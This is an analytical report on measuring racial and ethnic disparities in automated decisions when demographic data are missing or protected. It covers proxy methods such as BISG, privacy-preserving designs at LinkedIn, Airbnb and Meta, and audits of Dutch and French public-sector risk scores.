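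McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, propose a correction that compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose that, within one district, 80% of people with one surname and 10% of people with another belong to group B, and that a bank approves 44% of the first and 58% of the second. Group B membership is 70 points higher among people with the first surname, and their approval rate is 14 points lower, which implies that group B's approval rate is 14 / 0.7, or 20 points, lower than that of other people. In a test on North Carolina voters, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. It assumes that surnames are related to the outcome only through race. A loan officer who reacts to foreign-sounding names would break that assumption, because two members of group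 B could be treated differently because of their names.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

The auditor could also avoid such assumptions and report every gap that fits the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that more than one gap usually fits, however many records the auditor has. The exceptions are cases where the proxies perfectly predict either people's group or their outcomes. The paper also shows how to calculate the narrowest range certain to contain the true gap.

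Suppose there are two groups, and a district has $n$ applicants, of whom $k$ got loans and $m$ belong to group B. The number of group B members who got loans is then at least $\max(0,\,k+m-n)$ and at most $\min(k,\,m)$. This gives a range of 0 to 50 in the bank's first district and 0 to 150 in the second. The bank may therefore have approved none of group B, a gap of 70 points in favour of group A, or all of it, a gap of 55 points in favour of group B.

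The better proxy, which uses surnames, narrows the range to between 40 points in favour of group A and 10 points in favour of group B. An auditor who reported only this range could not say whether group B was worse off. Kallus and colleagues had the same problem with 14,903 real mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies. Every range contained both the true gap and zero. Their second test, on doses of a blood-thinning drug, produced much narrower ranges, but it used genetic data that predicted race very well, and few banks will have such data.

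Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, apply a similar idea to a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations and has census figures on occupation and ethnicity. Their software generates many possible combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that match both sources, and calculates the gap for each. In 25,000 simulations, the range of these gaps always contained the true gap but was 57 percentage points wide on average.

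They also suggest using the average of all the possible gaps as a single estimate and describe it as reliable, which seems too generous. Over all the simulations the errors nearly cancelled out, but their standard deviation was 15 points, so the estimate from a single audit could be far off. The simulations also covered only three yes-or-no variables. Still, a bank can sometimes act on the range of possible results without knowing the exact figure. In a test on census data about income, the model favoured men, and every possible result fell below the ratio of 0.8 that US employment regulators treat as a warning sign.

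Often an auditor has some people's answers but not others'. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, looked at audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Using American census surveys, Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from these methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. That looks alarming, but simply rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. (A rerun also drew somewhat different records, so not all of this was randomness in the software.)

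Tomar therefore wants auditors to publish each such rate with a baseline from the same audit, a list of the methods they considered, and the effects on combined groups such as Black women. The last point matters because a smaller gap is not always an improvement. One method, which set separate cut-offs for each group, usually closed gaps by making the model worse for everyone, and lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. These are sensible reporting rules, but they do not replace the missing data. Tomar always measured the results with the full labels, which an auditor with incomplete records cannot do.

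### The Dutch student grant

In a Dutch case, the auditors lacked individual data on ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO checked whether students who claimed the grant for living away from home actually lived away. It gave more than 350,000 students a risk score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. DUO classed a score of 60 or more as high risk, and its staff used the risk classes to decide whom to investigate.

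None of the three facts is about ethnicity, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. After people raised concerns, DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on students' migration background. The office supplied totals for each combination of education, age and distance, without revealing any individual's background. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

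Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, then tested whether software could have found the problem without these figures. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, the Dutch non-profit that audited DUO and publishes the software. The software starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it splits the cluster in which the risk classifications vary most into two groups of similar students, until further splits would make the clusters too small. A search like this will always find some differences by chance, so the researchers set aside 20% of the data to check whether the differences also appeared there.

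They ran it on 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out those for whom DUO had no usable score. It produced three clusters, and the researchers used the official totals to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background:

| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
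| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster that DUO suspected most therefore had by far the most students of non-European background. A second run on 50,233 vocational students from 2019 also matched the known disparity.

This is only a limited success for the software, because the three facts it used to form clusters were also the only inputs to DUO's score. It largely rediscovered DUO's rules, and anyone who read those rules could have seen that vocational students living near their parents scored high. The software might be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, whose rules nobody can read. But its output does not show which clusters are related to ethnicity. A person has to suspect the link, which the official figures confirmed in DUO's case.

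Those figures worked well because DUO gave two students with the same education, age and distance the same score, whatever their background. The covariance within each combination was therefore zero, and the error that hides most of the bank's gap did not arise. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds whenever the proxy includes everything that determines the decision. An auditor who can get official totals for each combination of a model's inputs can measure the model's gap without learning anyone's ethnicity. This is practical with three inputs and 160 combinations, but hardly practical with 50 inputs, because most combinations would contain too few people for their totals to be published.

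The totals could not show whether DUO's staff treated students with the same score differently when choosing whom to investigate. DUO had also manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students, so Holstege and colleagues could compare how often groups were classed as high risk but not how often they were wrongly suspected. A gap between groups does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because EU law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

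In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

### Is guessing someone's ethnicity an intrusion?

Defenders of guessing can argue that it collects no new data from anyone. The bank already has the applicant's name and address, the census tables are public, and no one has to answer an awkward question about which group they belong to.

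But if an applicant declines to state their ethnicity and the bank estimates it without telling them, they cannot refuse the estimate, and declining has achieved very little. The estimate may also be wrong, because it treats people as typical of their name. Someone who took a spouse's surname or was adopted from abroad may get a high probability of belonging to a group they have never been part of. Such an error barely affects an audit of 1,000 people, but it could harm that person if the estimate stayed in their file.

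EU law mostly takes the second view, because under the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling an estimate of ethnicity next to a customer's name can be special category data. The ruling does not seem to settle how accurate an estimate must be to count. If a district is 30% group B, assigning each resident a 30% probability reveals almost nothing about any of them, while a 95% probability based on a surname reveals a great deal. The purpose probably matters, since it would make little sense to treat every address book as a record of ethnicity, and a bank that runs BISG does so to estimate ethnicity.

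A European bank would therefore probably need the permission in Article 4a of the AI Act to guess applicants' groups, just as it would to ask them. That removes much of the reason for guessing. A random sample of about 300 applicants who state their own group would probably reveal a gap of 20 points, while guessing from the districts of all 1,000 applicants would show a gap of 1.25 points. Asking a sample is more accurate and arguably less intrusive, as long as most of the people asked answer. BISG would also be hard to copy in much of Europe, because it needs a census that records race and tabulates it by surname.

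Guessing is still useful when nobody can ask people which group they belong to, for instance when an auditor examines old decisions, or when too many people refuse to answer. How much it intrudes on their privacy then depends on what happens to the individual estimates. The bank could delete them once it has the totals, but applicants would have to trust it to do so. The Dutch arrangement required less trust because the statistics office already held the data and DUO received only totals. A company without such a partner can try to build the same separation into its software, as LinkedIn has done by combining BISG with encryption and random noise.

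## Can encryption and random noise allow measurement without exposure?

LinkedIn wants to know whether its AI systems treat members of different races equally, but only about 6% of its members in the United States have told it their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now tests for racial disparities anyway. One team has data on race, another has the AI system's results, and together they calculate group averages without showing each other their records. The encryption keeps the records private as long as both teams follow the rules, but nobody outside LinkedIn can check the averages.

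### Designs that LinkedIn rejected

The 6% answered a voluntary survey, so they may differ from other members. LinkedIn first tried to correct the survey results statistically. The corrected figures showed which group was worse off but not reliably by how much, and every AI system would have needed its own correction. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the system, mentions another option, inferring race from the affiliations that members express on the site. LinkedIn did not want to assign a race to anyone, and affiliations are unreliable evidence of race.

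It also rejected storing all the data in a single isolated place on disk, and randomly falsifying some survey answers, storing the result encrypted and decrypting it for each test. The second option would have left LinkedIn with a lasting table in which some members' race had been deliberately recorded incorrectly.

### The calculation step by step

The testing team, which works on responsible AI and data privacy, has the survey answers. For other members, it estimates race from surname and postcode with BISG. The product team runs the AI system and has the model's scores and the outcomes. The two teams then proceed as follows:

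1. The testing team makes a table with each member's number and six probabilities, one for each racial or ethnic category. It adds noise to the survey answers first.
2. It encrypts the member numbers with one key and the probabilities with another, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable table.
3. The product team adds a second layer of encryption to the member numbers, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
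4. The product team encrypts its own member numbers and test results, and sends those too.
5. The testing team adds its layer of encryption to these member numbers. Each member now has the same doubly encrypted number in both tables, so the team can match the rows. It then deletes the numbers.
6. The testing team decrypts the probabilities and uses them to calculate weighted totals from the encrypted results, which it cannot read.
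7. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

The matching works because the order of the two layers of encryption makes no difference. Suppose encrypting a number means raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by 23. The testing team's power is 3 and the product team's is 5. Member number 2 becomes 8 and then 16 if the testing team goes first, or 9 and then 16 if the product team does. The real system does something similar with numbers so large that nobody can practically work backwards. Without the shuffling in step 3, the testing team could use the order of the rows to tell which members were in the product team's data.

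Step 6 uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by ordinary ones, without being able to read them. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to group B, and test results of 1, 0 and 1. The weighted total of the results is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the probabilities add up to 1.4, so group B's average is 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%. The testing team calculates both totals in encrypted form and multiplies them by the same secret random number, such as 37. The product team decrypts 33.3 and 51.8, which give the same 64%, but doesn't learn the original totals.

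This kind of encryption doesn't allow numbers to be compared or sorted, so the product team does both before encrypting them. To find out whether a difference could be due to chance, the testing team repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the rows. Computing power is not a serious obstacle, since the 2024 version processed tables of 20 million rows on each side in less than an hour. The greater difficulty was finding bugs that appear only when two programs exchange encrypted data. LinkedIn spent at least ten times as much on testing the software as it would have for a comparable program run by one team.

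### Noise on the survey answers

The noise comes from randomised response, a method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. With six categories, the software keeps a true answer with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+5}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. Each of those five therefore has probability $q = 1/(e^{\varepsilon}+5)$. A true answer is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to appear as any particular false one, which is how the method satisfies differential privacy for each answer.

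Suppose the hypothetical bank used six categories, and all 1,000 applicants happened to belong to two of them, with 800 in group A and 200 in group B. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the software keeps 35% of the true answers. On average, 174 of the noisy answers would say group B, of which 70 would be true and 104 would come from members of group A. If $O$ is the number of answers that say group B and $n$ is the number of people, the bank can estimate the real size of the group as

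$$\frac{O - qn}{p - q} = \frac{174.1 - 129.6}{0.3522 - 0.1296} \approx 200.$$

The same correction works for approved applicants. About 90 of the 560 would appear to belong to group B, and the formula corrects this to 80, the true number. Without the correction, group B's approval rate would appear to be 52% instead of 40%.

| $\varepsilon$ | True answers kept | Measured gap without correction (true gap: 20 points) | Typical error in group B's corrected size (true size: 200) |
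|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6 points | 52 people |
| 3 | 80% | 16 points | 10 people |
| 4.5 | 95% | 19 points | 5 people |

LinkedIn uses $\varepsilon = 4.5$, which replaces 5.26% of answers. This little noise keeps the results accurate but gives members little protection on its own. If the six groups were equally common, someone who saw a member's noisy answer could guess that member's race correctly 95% of the time. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that the value is high and say that the system also relies on encryption, prompt deletion and internal rules.

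Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed the correction for noise as future work, and the formulas that LinkedIn published in 2026 do not include it. The omission probably matters little, because few members answered the survey and the software changes few of their answers. LinkedIn may distort the results more by reducing any probability above 82.5%, which it does partly so that nobody can recognise survey answers by their certainty. A member who states their race therefore counts as less than 0.825 of a member of that group, and the rest of their weight goes to groups they did not choose.

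### What LinkedIn's tests found

To check the encrypted calculation, LinkedIn's researchers invented 40,000 search queries whose results changed in quality by a known amount from each rank to the next. All nine measured changes were within 0.0003 of the true values. For example, the system measured a change of 0.3400 as 0.3397.

But race was unrelated to quality in these invented data, so the right answer was the same for every pair of groups. The system would have given that answer even if it had matched the race probabilities to the wrong members. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about whether the system can detect a real disparity.

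LinkedIn then tested two AI systems in use, the first of which ranks members. The researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. If the system unfairly ranked members of one group too low, those members would tend to be more relevant than the members just above them. The researchers found no statistically significant sign of this at any of the top six ranks.

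The second system recommends items to members, and the test compared the quality of its recommendations across six groups. The 96% confidence intervals for all the groups overlapped, which LinkedIn counts as no significant disparity. Every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test dataset, which would be impossible if the groups together made up that dataset. The researchers suspect that the test covered an unusual set of people, because it excluded members outside the United States and members in some states with their own privacy laws.

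Osoba and colleagues do not publish each group's scores in either test, so readers can't tell how large a disparity the tests might have missed. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is also strict. If two groups have equal margins of error, the gap between them must be about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary test of the difference would require. Some strictness is reasonable with six groups, because there are 15 pairs to compare and one could differ by chance, but it makes a finding of no disparity weaker evidence of equal treatment.

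The researchers also admit that they have not adapted BISG to LinkedIn's members and that the confidence intervals ignore BISG's errors, which can shrink measured disparities. They add that the system would be hard to use in the EU, where countries differ on which ethnic distinctions matter and how to define them.

A sample calculation shows why LinkedIn did not rely on the survey alone. The system estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior roles. An earlier LinkedIn analysis of survey answers alone had found 34.6% and 33.4%. The gaps between the two groups are similar, but the people who answered the survey seem to be considerably more senior than other members.

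### An independent partner

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed using secure computation for fairness tests, but with a regulator as the second party. In its design, people split their sensitive answers before anyone else sees them.

Suppose three applicants use 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and their answers are 1, 0 and 1. Each sends the regulator a random number from 0 to 99, and sends the bank a second number chosen so that the two add up to the answer once any hundreds are dropped. The regulator might receive 63, 20 and 45, and the bank 38, 80 and 56. Each list looks random on its own. But the regulator's numbers add up to 128 and the bank's to 174, for a total of 302, or 2 without the hundreds. This shows that two of the applicants belong to group B, but neither the bank nor the regulator knows which two. With more elaborate calculations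 on numbers split this way, the bank and the regulator can compare the groups' approval rates.

The paper describes how the bank and the regulator can certify that an existing model meets a fairness standard, train a new model that meets it, or check that the bank used the certified model for a particular decision. Without this last check, a bank could have a fair model certified and then use another one, so the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model and a refused applicant can ask for a check. In experiments on five datasets, certification took less than a second on a laptop, and training took between one minute and almost two hours.

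The bank and the regulator must not combine their shares, and the proof of privacy assumes that both follow the procedure. An independent regulator has less reason to break that rule than two teams with the same employer. LinkedIn also receives the survey answers whole, so members have to trust the company from the start.

### Airbnb and Meta

Airbnb, a website for booking places to stay, divides the work differently in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020 to find out whether guests of different races are equally likely to get a booking. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company wanted to measure perceived race because hosts discriminate according to what they see. Early internal research had also found BISG too inaccurate.

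Airbnb counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests, then adjusts the counts until at least $k$ guests share each record. For example, if two guests each had one acceptance, but one had one rejection and the other had two, both would be recorded as having 1.5 rejections. Airbnb removes unusual records, such as that of a guest with 11 acceptances. It then gives each record a random code and sends the codes, first names and photos to an outside partner in a file encrypted so that Airbnb can no longer open it. People at the partner judge each guest's race and return only the codes and their judgements.

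If everyone with the same blurred record were white, an employee who knew a guest's bookings could still work out that guest's race. Airbnb therefore changes some labels at random so that each set of identical records contains at least two races. The random changes prevent certainty but not a very good guess, because 99 of 100 identical records could still have the same label. Basu and colleagues accept this and chose not to use differential privacy, because they mainly wanted to stop someone from finding out many people's race with certainty, and because anyone interested in just a few guests could look at their photos. Airbnb also deletes the data after 30 days.

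The blurring makes effects harder to detect. In simulations with $k$ at 5 or 10, the smallest effect that Airbnb could reliably find rose by up to 20%, though a larger sample can offset this. Basu and colleagues had to simulate complete experiments to learn this. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes quicker checks that compare the booking records before and after blurring and need no data on race. Airbnb now uses the system to study more parts of its service.

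Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived as Black booked successfully 91.4% of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. According to Fortune (2022), the 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests. By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 to 1.4 points. The improvement is smaller when measured by failed bookings. Guests perceived as Black were about 46% more likely to fail than guests perceived as white in 2021, and still about 37% more likely in 2023. Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to letting more guests book without a host's approval and to making unanswered requests more prominent for hosts.

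Meta built its Variance Reduction System because of a lawsuit that it settled with the Justice Department in June 2022. It agreed to address racial and other disparities in who sees housing ads, and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the system compares the gender and estimated race of the people who have seen an ad with those of everyone who was eligible to see it. If the ad has been shown too little to a group, the system raises Meta's automatic bids for showing it to likely members of that group.

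Meta also estimates race with BISG, but it adds noise to the totals instead of to individual answers. Osoba and colleagues consider it safer to add noise to individual answers, because this protects each answer before anyone combines it with other data. That is true in principle, but the advantage is small when 95% of answers are unchanged. Adding noise to the totals also protects people who never answered a survey.

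| | Who has the data on race | Who could misuse them | What became of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Its testing team | A product team that designs a test to single people out, or managers who combine both teams' data | In use in 2026 |
| Airbnb | An outside partner sees names and photos, and Airbnb gets labels on blurred records | Someone at the partner, or an Airbnb employee who links labels to guests | Still in use in 2025, for more parts of the service |
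| Meta | Meta, with outside parties helping to process encrypted survey answers | Meta, which both estimates race and uses the totals to decide who sees ads | Under court oversight that was due to end on 27 June 2026 |

Airbnb's arrangement separates the data best, but Article 4a of the AI Act could make it hard to copy in the EU because Airbnb relies on an outside partner. LinkedIn's arrangement might comply more easily because the data stay inside the company.

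### Ways around the protection

A product team could try to learn someone's race by running the same test twice, the second time without that person. If the bank's group labels were exact, removing one approved applicant might lower group B's approval rate from 40% to 39.7% and leave group A's unchanged, which would show that the applicant belonged to group B. Noise on the other people's answers can hide such a small change, but LinkedIn prepares the data again for each test, so many repetitions would probably average the noise away. Ten tests at $\varepsilon = 4.5$ can total $\varepsilon = 45$, which guarantees practically no privacy.

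Members of small groups are easier to identify. If a test included only one Native American member, the group's average would be close to that member's result, which the product team already knows and could recognise. LinkedIn therefore requires a minimum number of records and forbids repeating a test with only a few records changed.

These rules would not stop a product team that invents its test results. It could enter 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else. The average for each group would then be that person's probability of belonging to the group, divided by the group's size. At the bank, an applicant with an 80% probability of belonging to group B would produce 0.8 / 200 = 0.004 for group B and 0.2 / 800 = 0.00025 for group A. Anyone who knew the group sizes could recover the 80%. A single test with 1,000 people would be enough, and the testing team would not notice because it cannot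 read the values. LinkedIn requires approval for new kinds of measurement, which may deter this, but noise on the totals would be a better defence.

The attack is mainly a risk to members who answered LinkedIn's survey. For other members, it reveals only a BISG estimate, which an outsider could also calculate.

The testing team can also learn that particular members were in the product team's data. In step 6 it sees the six probabilities without member numbers, but a rare surname in a particular postcode produces a distinctive set of probabilities, so the team could recalculate the estimates for all members and recognise some of them. It would not learn their results, but their presence in the data could be sensitive if the product were, say, a tool for people who want to leave their jobs. Badrinarayanan and colleagues hoped to keep the probabilities encrypted throughout in a later version.

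Neither team needs any of these tricks if LinkedIn decides to combine their data. The company still has the survey answers and the results, and a manager with authority over both teams could order them to combine the two. The encryption protects members from a curious employee or a thief who breaks into one team's files, but not from LinkedIn or a court that orders it to hand over the survey. It is still useful because LinkedIn can run each test without making a table of names and races that someone could misuse.

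Outsiders have to take the results on trust. Guidehouse reviewed Meta's system, and the Justice Department could take problems to court. Marketing Dive reports that Meta and the department chose Guidehouse together. Advertisers see much less. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta controls all the values in the ad auction and does not show advertisers the bids. LinkedIn and Airbnb publish results that they calculated themselves.

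Replacing LinkedIn's testing team with a regulator would solve only part of this problem. The regulator would know that the calculation was correct, but the company could still encrypt false results or leave out the members it treated worst. To detect that, the regulator would have to compare at least some of the encrypted records with the real decisions.

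## How much data does an outside auditor need to reach the right answer?

An auditor who receives too little data can miss a gap between groups, report one that does not exist, or name the wrong group as disadvantaged. Sending more data exposes more people and does not always improve the audit. A few accurate totals can show whether a gap exists more reliably than thousands of incomplete individual records.

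The most direct evidence comes from *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), which simulated audits by outsiders, first with complete data and then with deliberately degraded data.

### Simulated audits

The first simulation used the records of 25,835 people who left prison on parole in the US state of Georgia. The researchers trained a model to predict who would reoffend within three years, and the auditor compared its predictions for Black and white people. The second simulation used survey answers from 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. The model predicted who had public health insurance, so that an agency could help those without it, and the auditor compared its predictions for white people with those for Black and Native American people.

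The researchers trained the model on 70% of the people and kept the rest for the audit, about 7,750 people on parole or 66,500 in the survey. They repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. They treated the gap an auditor would measure with complete data as the right answer, with a 95% range to allow for chance.

The auditor had one of three levels of access:

- totals only, as a confusion matrix for each group
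- individual records, with the model's predictions or permission to query the model
- individual records without predictions, but with enough information about the model to train a copy

The researchers then damaged the data in five ways. They added noise to the totals, reduced the number of people, removed some of the model's inputs, deleted values for the disadvantaged group only, or replaced the real records with synthetic ones. The models had fairly small racial gaps, so to study large ones the researchers also changed people's recorded race until 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

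The table shows how many of the auditor's estimates fell within the 95% range. Except in the first row, the auditor had individual records and could get the model's predictions.

| Problem with the data | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the totals, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% of the people missing | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
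| Weakest input missing | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Six weakest inputs missing | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 5% of values missing from the five main inputs, disadvantaged group only | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records (from a generator called CTGAN) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |

This test is strict. An auditor who measures a gap of 17 points instead of 20 may fall outside the range and still correctly identify who is worse off. A low percentage therefore means only that estimates of the gap's size are unreliable.

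### When noise on the totals matters

Totals gave the best results and revealed the least about individuals. The researchers protected them with the Laplace method, which adds random noise to each count. One person can change a count by at most 1, and the probability that the noise is larger than $t$ in either direction is

$$\Pr(|\text{noise}| > t) = e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

The hypothetical bank approved 80 of group B's 200 applicants, a rate of 40%. If it publishes the number of approvals at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the average error is 2, and the published number is between 74 and 86 in 95% of cases. Dividing by 200 gives an approval rate of 37% to 43%, which is still clearly below group A's 60%.

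At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the average error is 100, which is larger than the count itself. The published count would be negative 22% of the time. About a third of the time it would be above 120, which would make group B's approval rate seem higher than group A's. But if the bank had 100 times as many applicants, the same noise would do little harm, because an error of 100 among group B's 20,000 applicants changes the approval rate by only half a percentage point.

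The simulations show the same pattern. With 1,000 people, the auditor needed an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5 or more to be reasonably safe from a wrong conclusion. With more than 5,000 people, 0.05 was enough.

The bank could add this noise to all eight cells of its table with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because each applicant is in only one cell. But the noise could badly distort the small counts. Only three approved members of group B would not repay, and the published number could easily be anything from −3 to 9. The bank wrongly approves 5% of group B's non-repayers and 13% of group A's, but if it published 9, group B's rate would appear to be 15%. Auditors will often have this problem when they compare narrower groups, such as older women in group B.

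### Smaller samples and incomplete records

With data on fewer people, the auditor's estimates were right on average but varied more. In one parole simulation, the model's predictions disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, the estimates showed white people at a disadvantage instead.

A single audit would probably name the wrong group less often than those rates suggest. In one simple random sample of 1,000 people from these data, chance would reverse a 7-point gap only about 1% of the time, or about 5% of the time with 500 people. The paper's simulations also vary the training data and repeatedly resample each sample, which makes their results vary more. An auditor who reports a range would usually call such a small sample inconclusive.

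Zaccour and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs at least several hundred people in each group, even with good data. The bank has only 200 applicants in group B, which is enough to detect its 20-point gap but not a five-point gap.

Missing inputs cause a different kind of error, which adding more people to the auditor's file would not correct. Suppose group B's scores are lower because its incomes are lower. If the bank removes income from the file to protect privacy, the auditor might enter the same average income for everyone and run the formula. The recalculated scores would then no longer show the difference between groups. The bank can avoid this by including the scores it gave, so that the auditor doesn't need to recalculate them.

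The results for missing inputs when the gap is large are probably too pessimistic. The researchers created those gaps by assigning race according to the model's original predictions, so any change to the predictions, even from losing a trivial input, weakens their link with race and shrinks the gap. In a real biased model, removing an input matters most when that input carries information about the group.

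The summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) advises taking an alarming result seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data more often hide a disparity than create one. There was an exception when the researchers deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records. This made large disparities look slightly smaller, but it also produced disparities where there were none. A real bank's files could have similar holes if the bank knows less about recent immigrants.

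An auditor who has to train a copy of the model needs many more records, because training uses most of them. On the parole data, the auditor would have needed about 160% more people for 90% of the estimates to fall within the range. An auditor also needs a larger sample if the model's maker trained it with differential privacy.

The simulations made the auditor's job easier in some ways than it would be in practice. They covered only two groups and yes-or-no predictions, and the auditor always knew each person's group and actual outcome, which real auditors often don't. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, could once compare only selection rates because it was refused outcome data on privacy grounds. The simulations also tested one problem at a time and damaged the data at random. An organisation that wants to look fair could instead choose which records to send, and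 a large, tidy sample would not protect the auditor against that.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic records performed worst of all, although they seem to offer both privacy and detail. Zaccour and colleagues created 100 synthetic audit files with each of four generators. In the PrivBayes files, treatment appeared equal whether the real gap was small or large. The other three generators preserved some of the gap but always understated it.

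A newer generator might do better, but the auditor could not tell, because checking whether an artificial file has preserved the gap requires the real file. The bank could check, but if it has already measured the gap in the real data, it might as well publish the noisy totals.

These results could help a bank justify using real data on ethnicity to test its model for bias. Article 4a of the AI Act allows this only if synthetic or other data would not be effective, and in these experiments synthetic data hid the bias.

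### The Dutch childcare benefit

Zaccour and colleagues cite the investigation of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal as an audit that compared men and women using only totals. The investigators' own report describes a different comparison and much fuller access.

The Dutch tax authority had forced some parents to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, often over small errors, and the scandal brought down the government. Several dozen people complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the authority had treated them more harshly because of their foreign descent. According to its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), the institute demanded data on all 527,838 people who received the benefit in 2014 and all 664,036 who received it in 2018. Its staff analysed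 the individual records at the tax authority's offices, on the authority's laptops.

Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that data protection rules kept the records inside the authority's systems. The institute waited about five months for the first set of data and about as long for the second.

It counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, even if they were also Dutch, or if records suggested that they had come to the Netherlands since 1989. This meant it did not have to ask anyone about their ethnicity or guess it. The tax authority had broken the law by recording applicants' second nationality, but that information now helped to show whom its checks had affected.

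In 2014, the authority's risk algorithm selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign descent for a check, but 0.33% of those of Dutch descent. For all the types of check that the institute examined, the figures were 21.4% and 11.0%. The institute compared the groups using odds ratios, where the odds are the share of people checked divided by the share not checked. For all checks together, the odds were 2.19 times as high for people of foreign descent. The report describes this as being selected 2.19 times as often, which slightly overstates the difference, because 21.4% is about 1.9 times 11.0%.

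All these figures fit into two-by-two tables, so the tax authority could have sent only totals. But with the individual records, the institute could also look for innocent explanations. The gap remained when the institute compared parents of the same sex, parents with similar numbers of children, or parents who used the same kind of childcare. Among parents who used childminders, for example, the authority checked 19.2% of people of foreign descent and 7.9% of people of Dutch descent.

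The institute could also count things that nobody had tabulated. The authority kept no standard record of which parents it had accused of intent or gross negligence, so those figures came from a search of officials' notes. The institute warns that the search may have missed some cases and wrongly included others, which a finished table would not have shown.

The institute did not need to know who had committed fraud. Under EU case law, people can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination by showing that a practice affects a considerably larger share of one group, and the institute found enough evidence for this presumption. According to the government's response in Officiële bekendmakingen, the tax authority must therefore prove in each case that it did not break equal treatment law.

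### The French family allowance score

In France, outside auditors had the scoring formula but not the records of the people scored. CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, gives benefit recipients a risk score to help decide whom to check. Every month it calculates more than 13 million scores from data on more than 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

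La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained source code through freedom of information requests and a long legal battle, as it recounts in *Fight against algorithmic social control*. It published its audit in November 2023. A document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, explains how the score works. Each variable has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The software adds up the coefficients that apply and converts the total into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest risk.

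Because the auditors had the source code, they could calculate scores for invented but typical households without first training an approximate copy of the model, as the simulations had required. They found that a low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits all raised a household's suspicion score.

This method shows how the formula treats a certain kind of household, but only CNAF has the records that would show how many such households it checked or wrongly suspected. La Quadrature du Net later obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, it says, acknowledges the algorithm's discriminatory effects. A coalition of 25 organisations has submitted the study to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and is asking for a ban.

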